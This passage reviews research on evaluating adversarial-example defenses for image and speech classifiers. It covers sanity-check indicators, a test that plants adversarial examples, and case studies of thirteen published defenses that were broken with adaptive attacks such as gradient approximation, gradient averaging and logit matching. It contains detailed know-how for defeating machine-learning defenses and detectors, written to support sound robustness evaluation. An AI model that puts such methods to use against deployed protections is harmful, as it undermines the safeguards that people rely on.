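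### What a pass or a failure is worth

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into six automatic indicators. One runs an unlimited attack on a few images and reports any failure. Another checks whether the loss was still improving in the attack's last ten steps. They tried the indicators on seven published defenses, using 100 test images for each. The original attacks had left the defenses with 32% to 95% accuracy, and every attack set off at least one indicator. After they fixed the problems in the attacks, accuracy was 9% or lower for every defense. Two evaluations they considered sound, one of an undefended model and one of an adversarially trained model, set off no indicators.

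However, a failed check shows a flaw in the attack, and the defense may still be good. Pintor and colleagues also ran two automatic attacks without a budget limit on six other published models. Such attacks should always succeed, but each failed on at least two of the ten sampled images for every model. They called the evaluations unreliable but did not break the models, so the flaw may matter little at the budgets for which the designers claimed robustness.

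Passing the sanity checks is even weaker evidence, because a defense can pass them when the attack misses many adversarial examples. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) showed that iterative attacks beat single-step ones on its defense and that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and concluded that the defense did not obfuscate gradients. The designers' own attack left 32.32% accuracy, but Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) reported in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that a stronger gradient attack left 0.71%. The weaker attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for nearly a third of the images.

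### Planting adversarial examples

Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more demanding test, in which an evaluator plants an adversarial example in a modified copy of the defense and checks whether the attack can find one. They compare a defense paper to a mathematical proof, which a critic can reject by pointing to one wrong line, without proving the opposite. Critics of a defense have normally had to break it. This test lets them show instead that the attack misses adversarial examples known to exist, which is like finding the wrong line. The defense might still work, but the evaluation is not evidence that it does.

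A typical classifier has many layers that turn an image into a list of features, and a last layer that turns the features into class scores. The test replaces the last layer but keeps the feature layers, so anything in them that hampers the attack remains.

For each test image, the evaluator usually draws 999 random variants from inside the budget and one from a corner of it, where every pixel value has changed by the full ε. The evaluator then trains a new last layer to give one label to the original and the 999 inner variants, and a different label to the corner image. If the new layer labels all 1,001 images correctly, the corner image is an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and its label differs from the original's. Otherwise, the evaluator skips that test image, which happened for only a few images with one defense. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer's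 scores to match the old range, because very large or small scores can affect whether an attack works.

The evaluator then runs the original attack on the new classifier. The attack does not have to find the planted image, since any image within the budget that gets the other label counts as a success. The score is the fraction of test images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The evaluator also tries 400 random guesses per image to measure how easy the task is.

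Defenses that include a detector need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted image is one that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version, because a detector tuned for the original task may reject very little in the new one. In the inverted version, the attack must therefore find an image that the detector rejects. Passing both versions shows that the attack takes the detector into account.

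Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses. (The set overlaps with the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 but is not the same.) Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those defenses, and the remaining two were new discoveries:

- The attack on a 2021 defense by Sarkar and colleagues scored 0.04. The evaluation code had left some layers updating themselves, so the model changed while it was under attack. After the re-testers froze those layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
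- The attack on a 2020 detector by Yang and colleagues ignored the detector, and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack aimed at the classifier and the detector together scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The other two evaluations passed the test although they were flawed. One attack tried to move each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the prediction. The test can't catch this mistake because the modified classifier labels every original image correctly. For the other defense, random guesses succeeded on more than 75% of the images, so the task was too easy to distinguish good attacks from bad ones.

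The test can also be too strict. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses still scored below 0.95, so an attack can fail the test and still break the defense. Zimmermann and colleagues take these scores as a sign that even better attacks exist, which is plausible. The results also do not show how often a sound evaluation of a robust model would fail the test, because all thirteen original evaluations were flawed.

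The test result depends heavily on how hard the evaluator makes the task. Adding inner variants makes it harder, and planting more images makes it easier. The evaluator can also shrink the target by moving the border between the two labels closer to the planted image. On the 2019 defense that had passed the ordinary checks, moving the border lowered the scores of two weak attacks, while the strong attack's score stayed at 1.0.

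Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack scores almost perfectly, then checking that random guesses do much worse. If no setting gives a near-perfect score, the attack has failed. Because designers can choose the setting at which their own attack passes, a score means little unless they also report the success rate of random guesses.

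The test works with any attack, including those that use no gradients, but it assumes that the defense has a simple last layer the evaluator can replace. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to two defenses with other designs, and expect this to be harder or impossible for some classifiers built on generative models.

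## Which of the thirteen defenses broken in 2020 showed warning signs?

By 2020 most designers of defenses had accepted that they should attack their own work. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-tested thirteen recent defenses and broke every one, meaning that accuracy under attack fell well below what the designers had reported.

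"Nearly all" overstates how many of the thirteen papers used adaptive attacks. By their own account, three contained no explicit adaptive attack, and at least two others relied on standard attacks. Still, adaptive attacks had become more common since 2017, which makes the result more troubling, because designers who followed the advice to build them still wrongly concluded that their defenses were robust.

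### How the re-testers worked

Three of the four authors, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, had also worked on the 2019 guidance. The four considered only defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, because independent reviewers had found that work sound. Each defense also had to illustrate a distinct idea, so if two looked likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They kept every case they selected, whatever the result. The sample is weak evidence of what share of all published defenses would fail, and it mostly leaves out variants of adversarial training, the approach with the best record.

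Every case study begins by explaining how the defense works, inviting the reader to think about how to attack it, and saying why the re-testers picked it. It then presents the hypotheses they formed from reading the paper and the code, their first experiments, the final attack, and lessons and exercises. The re-testers described their steps in the order they took them, because earlier papers had usually shown only the successful attack, so readers could not learn how it was found. All thirteen defenses claimed to withstand white-box attackers, and the re-testers kept to each paper's own perturbation limits. The designers of twelve defenses confirmed the results, and the thirteenth team did not reply.

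NeurIPS accepted the paper by Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, although the first reviews were mixed, according to its meta-review. One reviewer, from the security field, called the result sobering and took it as evidence of how weak the accepted defense papers were. The same reviewer wanted a much more exact statement of what each attacker could query. Another complained that the attacks used only known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues saw that as the point, since it meant that designers already had the tools to test their defenses properly but were not using them well.

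The reviewer who wanted new techniques also asked how many of the thirteen defenses needed a carefully designed attack. PGD with better settings had broken several, and AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had run on more than 50 classifiers, chooses such settings automatically. The published paper partly answers this question. Croce and Hein had tested AutoAttack on four of the thirteen, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attack succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot run directly on many of the others, such as those that detect and reject adversarial examples.

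### Eight suspicious evaluations

Eight of the thirteen papers omitted a check that the 2019 guidance recommends or reported a result that should have raised doubts. The faults in the other five evaluations were mostly subtler. The table compares the original results with those of Tramèr and colleagues. Percentages are accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 unless noted otherwise. A budget of 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the usual 8/255.

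| Defense | Warning sign | Original result | Re-tested result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | About 40% accuracy on digits at ε = 0.5 | 57% at ε = 0.031 | Under 5% |
| Temporal dependency (speech) | An attack with no limit sometimes failed | Detector caught some unlimited attacks | Every attack succeeded; median change 46, against 41 with no defense |
| Generative classifiers | Some accuracy left at very large budgets | Above 0% at ε = 25/255 | Attack always succeeded at ε = 8/255 |
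| Sparse Fourier transform | No adaptive attack | 77.7% on digits with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 changed pixels enough, against 15 with no defense |
| EMPIR | No explicit adaptive attack | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |
| Mixup inference | Adaptive attack did little better than an oblivious one | About 57% at ε = 8/255 | 43.9%, against 42.5% with no defense |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Few steps; no attack that queried the model | 50.0% at ε = 8/255 | 0.16% |
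| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48.4% at ε = 0.01 | 0% |

Every defense in the sample was broken, so these cases cannot show how often a sound defense would have the same warning signs. The sparse Fourier and ensemble diversity papers came out shortly before the 2019 guidance, so neither could have used it.

### Accuracy where there should be almost none

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, borrowed error-correcting codes from telecommunications. Their system gives each class a codeword. If the codewords have 32 bits, for example, any two differ in 16 of them. Several separate networks each predict a few of the bits, and the system chooses the class whose codeword matches best. To change the answer, an attacker has to flip many bits across several networks. With 32-bit codewords, accuracy on CIFAR-10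 under PGD was 57.4%, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's adversarially trained network.

Verma and Swami also plotted accuracy against budget and cited the 2019 guidance when they interpreted the result. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image solid gray, so accuracy should be about 10% at most. They made the point about gray images themselves, but in the same paragraph they misread the curve, calling its steep fall around 0.5 "crucial evidence" that their defense did not mask gradients. The curve is based on only 200 test images, but sampling error cannot explain the gap between 10% and 40%. The 2019 NeurIPS meta-review called the results "very promising" and did not mention the problem.

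The fault was in the program, which took logarithms, then exponentials, then logarithms again after the networks produced their bits. Some of these steps cancel out mathematically, but on a computer they lose so much precision that the gradients become unreliable. The re-testers removed the unnecessary steps and used a loss function based on the raw scores, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then ran the attack toward each of the nine wrong labels from five random starting points, and accepted any image along the way that fooled the model, even if the last one did not. Those 45 runs per image brought accuracy below 5%.

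The idea of using error-correcting output codes may itself have some value. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) tested ensembles that use these codes with adaptive attacks and found them more robust than ordinary ensembles.

Temporal dependency, a defense for speech recognition, showed a similar contradiction. An attacker can add faint noise to a recording so that software transcribes it as a phrase the attacker chose. The defense transcribes the opening of the recording separately and compares the result with the opening of the full transcript. If the two differ too much, it treats the recording as adversarial.

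Its designers had tried three adaptive attacks, one of which looked almost exactly right to Tramèr and colleagues. But this attack sometimes failed to fool the detector even with no limit on the noise it could add. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so Tramèr and colleagues were confident that this one contained an error. They could not look for the error because the designers had not released the attack's code.

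They reimplemented the attack from its description. It pushes the full transcript toward the target phrase, and the transcript of the recording's opening toward the beginning of that phrase. Matching the opening to the current full transcript would work less well, because the two aims would conflict while both were changing. The hardest version of the defense picks the length of the opening at random, so the attack had to work for openings of 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once. It succeeded every time, with a median change to the sound wave of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, about 12% more than without the defense.

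The warning sign for generative classifiers was less clear-cut. A generative classifier scores how well the image and each possible label together fit a learned model of the data, whereas most classifiers go straight from image to label. This defense combined four terms per label, averaged over ten random draws, and added a detector that rejected unusual results. Its designers' attacks left some accuracy even at ε = 0.5 on digits and 25/255 on CIFAR-10. That is possible, but a good attack should leave very little accuracy at perturbations this large.

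The re-testers tried random perturbations with many restarts, and after a few thousand attempts accuracy on digits fell below 50%. Because ten draws were too few for a stable answer, even an unaltered digit had a 5% to 10% chance of getting the wrong label each time. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until it was mislabeled. At a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one error in 50 attempts is about 92%.

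They wanted adversarial examples that worked more reliably, so they compared the four terms and found that only one differed much between labels. PGD on that term alone, with 100 draws instead of ten, brought accuracy below 5% on both datasets. The detector still caught 10% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and 20% on digits. For CIFAR-10, they then altered each image until its internal features resembled those of a photograph from another class. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

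### Attacks that left out the defense

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, defended against an attacker who can change only a limited number of pixels but can set them to any value. Like JPEG compression, their method relies on the fact that a few wave patterns capture most of a picture. For handwritten digits, it keeps the 40 strongest patterns. The method alternates between estimating these patterns and estimating which pixels the attacker changed, then passes a cleaned-up image to a classifier trained on compressed pictures.

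Bafna and colleagues proved that the cleaned-up image is close to the compressed original, whichever pixels the attacker picks. This guarantee covers the image but not its label, so there may be adversarial examples within the remaining distance. They noted this possibility but thought it unclear how an attacker could exploit it, because they believed their defense was non-differentiable, meaning that an attacker could not compute gradients through it.

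Their experiments tested an oblivious attack, which altered images to fool the classifier alone, and the algorithm then cleaned them up. Changing 55 pixels reduced accuracy on digits from 98.7% to 31.1%, and cleaning restored it to 77.7%. In hindsight the result also looks too good, because later research found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a digit differently.

Tramèr and colleagues expected an adaptive attack to succeed easily, and it did. Every step of the algorithm was in fact differentiable, so they rewrote it in software that computes gradients automatically, placed it in front of the classifier, and ran an existing attack on the two together. The attack needed to change a median of only 14.8 pixels to change the label, about the same as the 15 it had needed on an undefended network.

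EMPIR was also tested with standard attacks. It takes a majority vote of three networks, one that uses full precision and two that round many of their numbers to two or four bits. Rounding is a common cause of masked gradients, although EMPIR's code did include a way to approximate the gradients through the rounding.

The re-testers averaged the probabilities from the three networks and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. They did not expect this to work well, because an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks and effort spent on the third is wasted. But it reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031. The designers had reported 13.5% at ε = 0.1. True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, so the correct figure at ε = 0.1 is also at most 1.5%.

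Mixup inference came with an adaptive attack, but a poor one. The defense blends the input with each of 15 other images, using 60% input and 40% other image, and averages the model's scores for the blends. The designers hoped that blending would weaken the attacker's changes. On an adversarially trained model, accuracy was 63.4% under an oblivious attack and about 57% under the adaptive one. This small difference was a warning sign, because an adaptive attack should normally do much better than an oblivious one.

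The paper described the adaptive attack in two different ways, and the code showed that the designers had run PGD several times on the same image and averaged the resulting adversarial examples. If none of the runs is effective, their average is unlikely to be much better. The re-testers instead included the blending in the attack and averaged the gradient over the blends at every step. Fifty steps reduced accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without blending, so nearly all of the reported benefit disappeared. The re-testers stopped at fifty because each step took a lot of computation, and they thought more steps or repeats would probably lower accuracy further.

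### Gradients destroyed on purpose

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes a defense that masks gradients deliberately, whereas most designers who masked gradients did so by accident. Each layer of the network keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and a layer produces 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 0.4, it passes on 5.0 and 3.1. If a tiny change to the image then raises the 3.0 to 3.2, the layer passes on 5.0 and 3.2 instead. This switches one set of connections off and another on, so the output jumps, and the gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect it.

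In their strongest version, each layer kept a tenth of its values. Combined with adversarial training, this gave 50.7% accuracy under attack in the preprint (Tramèr and colleagues quote 50.0%), against 43.6% for the same network with ordinary layers. Xiao and colleagues plotted the network's loss, found it extremely jagged, and attributed the network's robustness to this. A reader following the 2019 guidance would instead see the plot as a reason to distrust every gradient attack in the paper.

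Xiao and colleagues knew that attackers had broken earlier defenses with masked gradients by replacing the part that masked them with a smooth approximation, but they knew of no such approximation for their own defense. They also compared white-box and black-box attacks, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended. The white-box attacks did better, as they should when gradients are not masked. But the black-box attacks only used examples transferred from other networks, and none queried the defended network itself. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they could hardly refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

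The evaluation had other gaps. It ran PGD for 40 steps and most other attacks for 20, all without repeats, and did not plot accuracy against budget. When the re-testers increased PGD to 400 steps, the loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. A close-up of the loss showed plateaus with sudden drops between them, even for changes of less than 0.1%.

The slope at a single point was therefore useless, so the re-testers estimated the average slope over a wider area by sampling 20,000 random perturbations around the image at each step. After 100 steps, or about two million samples per image, the attack had cut accuracy to 0.16% with adversarial training and 0% without it. The defense had made adversarial training far less effective than it is on an ordinary network.

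### Tuning an ordinary attack

Breaking the ensemble diversity defense took no such ingenuity. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) proposes training three networks together and averaging their predictions. The training rewards the networks for agreeing on the right label but spreading their remaining probability over different wrong ones. For a photograph of a dog, one network might give small probabilities to car, frog and ship, and another to plane, truck and cat. A change to the image that makes one network classify the dog as a ship should then be less likely to fool the others.

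Nothing in this design interferes with gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected standard attacks to work. The designers had run seven. Three of them, BIM, PGD and MIM, are so similar that if one fails the others probably will too. Their results also contained two oddities:

- At ε = 0.02, the lowest accuracy under these three attacks was 30.4%, against 27.8% for an adversarially trained ensemble. A defense that beats adversarial training without using it would be a surprise, yet the designers did not comment on it. The comparison is not as one-sided as it sounds, because under PGD alone the adversarially trained ensemble was ahead, with 32.8%.
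- At ε = 0.01, BIM left 46.6% accuracy and PGD 48.4%. The only difference between them is that BIM starts from the original image and PGD from a random point within the budget, which usually helps.

Both oddities suggested that the attacks had stopped too early. The designers had used 10 steps of size ε/10, which can move a pixel value by at most ε in total. BIM starts in the middle of the permitted range, so it can just reach either edge if it never changes direction. PGD starts at a random point, which may be near one edge and therefore almost 2ε, or 20 steps, from the other. On average, half of the values start on the opposite side of the middle from the edge they need to reach, and 10 steps cannot get them there. This probably explains why the random start was a handicap.

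The re-testers began with the designers' own code and trained model at ε = 0.01, and changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings: 10 steps of size ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several repeats of that attack | 0% |

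Larger steps alone removed nearly half of the apparent robustness, with no extra computation. Ten steps of the new size cover 3ε, enough to cross the whole range. Adding more steps then let the attack follow curves in the loss instead of moving in almost a straight line. Repeating the attack from different random starts helped because each run can get stuck in a different place, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds.

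The last two rows come from the Brendel & Bethge attack. PGD starts close to the original image and moves outward, whereas this attack starts from an image the model already misclassifies, far outside the budget, and follows the border between right and wrong answers back toward the original. The re-testers made the starting images with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.15, fifteen times the real budget, and then ran the Brendel & Bethge attack for another 20 steps.

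Running PGD for more than 250 steps did not change the result, so by the usual test the attack had converged. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported 10% robust accuracy for a model whose true robust accuracy was zero.

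## What did the 2020 case studies find that a checklist would miss?

The original evaluation of the ensemble diversity defense used an attack with the right goal but stopped it too soon. In most of the five remaining cases, the original attack had the wrong goal. PGD only raises the loss, and whoever writes the attack decides how to calculate that loss. Most of the sanity checks in the 2019 guidance test how well the attack raises the loss. An evaluator can double the steps, restart from random points and plot the loss without learning whether a higher loss brings the attacker closer to success.

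Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. This is separate from how easy the loss is to optimize. When a defense masks its gradients, an adversarial example may well have the highest loss, but the attack can't find it. If the loss is inconsistent, even a perfect optimizer might return an image that the defense handles correctly.

### Asymmetrical adversarial training

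In the case of asymmetrical adversarial training, the designers "seemed to have done everything right", and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to withstand their attacks. It uses a separate detector for each class. The cat detector, for example, is trained to give high scores to unaltered images of cats and low scores to all other images, including ones altered to raise its score.

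The defense has two versions. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The generative version picks the label whose detector gives the highest score, without a separate classifier, and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold.

To beat the integrated version with a picture of a cat, an attacker has to make the classifier answer, say, "dog" and then get the dog detector to accept the image. The designers' attack maximized

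$$L(x',y)=\begin{cases}\max_{i\neq y} z_i(x')-z_y(x') & \text{if the classifier still answers } y\\[4pt] \max_{i\neq y} h_i(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here y is the correct label, zᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i, and hᵢ is the score from that class's detector. The top line raises a wrong class above the right one. Once the classifier is wrong, the bottom line takes over and raises the scores of the wrong classes' detectors. But only one of those detectors matters, the one for the label the classifier has just given. (The re-testers describe this objective as raising all the wrong detectors. As written, it rewards only the highest of them, but that may still not be the one that matters.)

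Suppose the classifier now labels the image "dog", the dog detector gives −3, the frog detector gives −1, and the system accepts scores above 0. If the attack raises the frog score to 5, the loss rises from −1 to 5. The system still rejects the image because it checks only the dog detector's score, so the attack has wasted part of its perturbation budget.

An obvious repair is to raise the score of whichever detector matches the classifier's current answer. The re-testers decided against this, because if the answer switched from "dog" to "frog" halfway through, the work on the dog detector would be lost. They fixed a target label t in advance and maximized

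$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases} z_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') & \text{while this is below } \kappa\\[4pt] h_t(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The constant κ is a small safety margin. Once the target label leads by κ, the attack stops optimizing against the classifier, because the defense ignores the classifier's confidence, and optimizes only against the target label's detector. The objective's value can drop when the attack switches, but within each stage a higher value always means the attack is closer to succeeding. The researchers who re-tested the defense ran 100 steps of PGD toward each of the nine wrong labels and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

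For the generative version, the designers' attack maximized only the highest score among the wrong detectors:

$$L(x',y)=\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x')$$

If the cat detector gives 6 and the dog detector 2, adding 10 to both raises this loss by 10, but the answer is still "cat". An attack on this loss can fail even with no limit on the perturbation, so the unlimited-budget check from 2019 might have exposed the problem. The re-testers again chose a target and made its detector overtake the others before raising its score further:

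$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases} h_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t} h_i(x') & \text{while this is below } \kappa\\[4pt] h_t(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At the same 5% false-positive rate, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves. The re-testers suspect a gap in the training, which teaches the dog detector to reject altered cat images but does not teach the cat detector to keep recognizing them.

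The re-testers thought that 11% and 37% were close to the true figures. Neither the defense nor the attack was complicated, and doubling the steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The designers' attack might have passed those two checks too, since both test how thoroughly an attack searches, not what it searches for.

### Matching what the defense measures

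*The Odds are Odd* proposes a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are more fragile than ordinary images. The detector adds random noise to an image many times and rejects the image if the predicted class's lead over any other class shrinks too much. The paper reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs, partly because the paper reported little besides detection rates.

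The 2020 case studies split the detection score into its two terms, the lead without noise and the lead with noise. The invented numbers below show why standard attacks fail.

| Image | Lead without noise | Lead with noise | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial example from PGD | 28 | 7 | 21 |
| Adversarial example with the smallest possible change | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |

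PGD keeps increasing the wrong label's lead, so the classifier's confidence in that label is suspiciously high. An attack that minimizes the change to the image stops just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can move the image back across. The designers had also tried PGD with gradients averaged over the noise. This makes the wrong label more stable under noise, but its lead without noise can still be abnormally large.

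A successful adversarial example had to look ordinary on both terms. The re-testers therefore took an unaltered photograph x_t from another class and altered their own image until its raw scores, or logits, matched that photograph's. In symbols, they minimized

$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

This attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one type of noise and 10% when it combined ten. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some ordinary photographs. The designers had also tried averaging, but it helped little because they combined it with the wrong objective. Matching logits would probably work less well against an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to imitate another image's logits on such a model.

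*Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy* also required an attack objective closer to what the defense calculates. Its network turns an image into a list of features and picks the class whose fixed center is nearest to those features. The designers ran standard attacks on the usual loss, using the negative distance to each center as that class's raw score. The highest score tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, a gap large enough to make the gradients vanish.

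Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. This worried the researchers re-testing the defense, because rescaling should not make a sound attack stronger. They then ignored the scores and moved each image's features directly toward the center of each wrong class in turn, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at ε = 0.031. A reviewer with the checklist could have objected that the original paper contained no adaptive attack, but would not have found this objective in the checklist.

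### Approximating and averaging gradients

ME-Net discards a large random share of an image's pixels, estimates the whole image from the rest, and classifies the result. This makes gradient attacks harder because the estimation step has no usable gradient and the discarded pixels are different each time.

Athalye and colleagues had described a method for getting around the first obstacle, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). To compute a gradient, software runs the image forward through the model, then works backward from the loss, multiplying the slopes of the components. If one component rounds its input, for example from 0.43 to 0.4, its slope is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. BPDA uses the real component on the forward pass but replaces it with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. For a component that returns roughly what it receives, the replacement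 can be the identity function, g(x) = x, whose slope is 1.

The usual answer to randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT), the gradient averaging that had defeated the random-resizing defense in 2018. If g(x, r) is the gradient for one random draw r, the attack follows the average over n draws:

$$\bar{g}(x)=\frac{g(x,r_1)+g(x,r_2)+\dots+g(x,r_n)}{n}$$

ME-Net's designers used BPDA and repeated their attack from several random starting points, but they did not average the gradient over many random choices of pixels at each step. Each step therefore followed the gradient for a single choice, and the gradient for the next choice could point in a different direction. Repeating the attack more times doesn't fix this, because each step still uses only one choice.

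Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the designers' attack, which left 35% accuracy on a normally trained model and 50% on an adversarially trained one. Averaging over 40 random choices at each step reduced accuracy to 15% and 32%. The checklist includes averaging over randomness, so following it would have caught this error. The designers' own two adaptive attacks had also done much worse than PGD with BPDA, which should have raised doubts.

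The re-testers then investigated why any accuracy was left. BPDA assumes that the cleaned-up image is close to the original, but the estimation step barely filled in the missing pixels. A more precise approximation made the attack slightly weaker. Next they attacked the classifier alone, without the random masking or the estimation, and were surprised that they could not get its accuracy below 10%. The classifier had not been trained on adversarial examples, but training on damaged images had apparently made it slightly robust, so the designers' idea had some merit.

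However, adding ME-Net to adversarial training made the network less robust. The network keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, but only 32% with both. This is probably because the designers generated their training examples with the weak, unaveraged attack, so the model never learned to resist a stronger one.

### Four loss terms and a missing sign

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* describes a detector that accepts an input only if it passes two tests. Random noise must not change the predicted probabilities much, and a gradient attack must be able to change the label within a set number of steps. An adversarial example close to the border between two classes tends to fail the noise test, and one far beyond the border fails the step test. The designers assumed that no adversarial example would pass both.

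Their adaptive attack combined four goals in one loss:

$$L=\lambda L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4$$

The term L₁ rewards fooling the classifier, and L₂ rewards keeping the prediction stable under noise. L₃ and L₄ keep the image close to the decision boundary by rewarding a prediction that a single gradient step can change. Stability and closeness to the boundary conflict, and a large gain on one term can hide a failure on another. Only L₁ had an adjustable weight, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that it dominated so much that the other three terms hardly affected the result.

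They also noticed an odd gap in the results of the designers' ordinary attacks. At ε = 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% with another common one, though the two normally differ by a few points at most. They found in the code that the designers' version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, so each step shrank with the gradient instead of staying a fixed size. With the usual loss, the gradient can be as large as 1 when the model rates two labels about equally likely and 10⁻⁵ or less when it is confident, so the attack hardly changed images that the model classified confidently.

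The designers said they had left the sign function out of PGD on purpose. But their detector also used this version, counting its steps to estimate an input's distance to the decision boundary. The researchers who re-tested the defense thought it would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

Their own attack used 100 steps of standard PGD, without combining any terms, to make a confident adversarial example. It then blended that example with the original image and searched for a blend that passed both tests. Trying 1,000 proportions was slow and sometimes missed the right blend, which could contain less than 0.01% of the adversarial image. A binary search, which narrows the range after each attempt, solved both problems. Accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and the detector caught nothing on either.

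### The themes and their limits

Tramèr and colleagues summarized what had worked as six themes and one general principle, which they called a meta-theme. The five cases illustrate all of them.

| Theme | Advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0 (meta-theme) | Keep the attack simple, and add complexity only when something simpler fails | A binary search replaced four loss terms in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* |
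| T1 | Attack the whole defense, or something close to it | The attack on ME-Net included its masking and estimation steps |
| T2 | Find the parts that matter most and target them | Attacking ME-Net's classifier alone revealed where its remaining robustness came from |
| T3 | Adapt the objective to make the attack easier | Matching an ordinary image's logits defeated *The Odds are Odd* |
| T4 | Make sure the loss function is consistent | The new attack on asymmetrical adversarial training raised only the relevant detector's score |
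| T5 | Try different optimization methods and settings | Separate runs toward each wrong center broke *Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy* |
| T6 | Use a strong adaptive attack for adversarial training | ME-Net's weak training attack left it less robust than adversarial training alone |

T0 helps mainly with finding mistakes, because a simple attack can fail for only a few reasons, while an attack with four loss terms can fail in many ways at once.

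The themes are not strict rules. T1 favors attacking the whole defense at once and T2 favors targeting one part, so the evaluator has to judge which suits the defense. The re-testers knowingly ignored T4 when they attacked EMPIR, the vote among three networks, and the attack still worked. They also asked readers not to use their attacks as templates. Several of the flawed evaluations had come about because designers reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without rethinking it for their own.

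### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", and that no tool will be able to evaluate a defense comprehensively. They argue that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't show that a program couldn't study each defense and design a new attack for it, as an expert does.

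Croce and Hein make the case for a standard ensemble such as AutoAttack as a minimum test, because even designers who try to follow the 2019 guidance can get the evaluation wrong. Its results on three of the thirteen defenses are mixed:

- On k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy, while the hand-designed attack left 0.16%.
- On the normally trained model from *Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy*, it left 0%, at least as good as the hand-designed attack.
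- On ME-Net with adversarial training, it left 26.3%, which is lower than the re-testers' 32%, although the two teams may have tested different trained models.

A program can also choose the attack to suit the defense. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, split known attacks into reusable parts and had a program search for the best combination. The parts include attack algorithms and their settings, loss functions such as logit matching, and changes to the network such as BPDA. On 10 of the 24 defended models they tested, the search found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it did about as well or slightly better.

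This automates much of the trial and error, but a person still has to invent the parts. Yao and colleagues point out that breaking the thirteen defenses re-tested in 2020 required nine different objectives. In 2021, Yao and colleagues thought that finding truly new attacks was too creative to automate fully.

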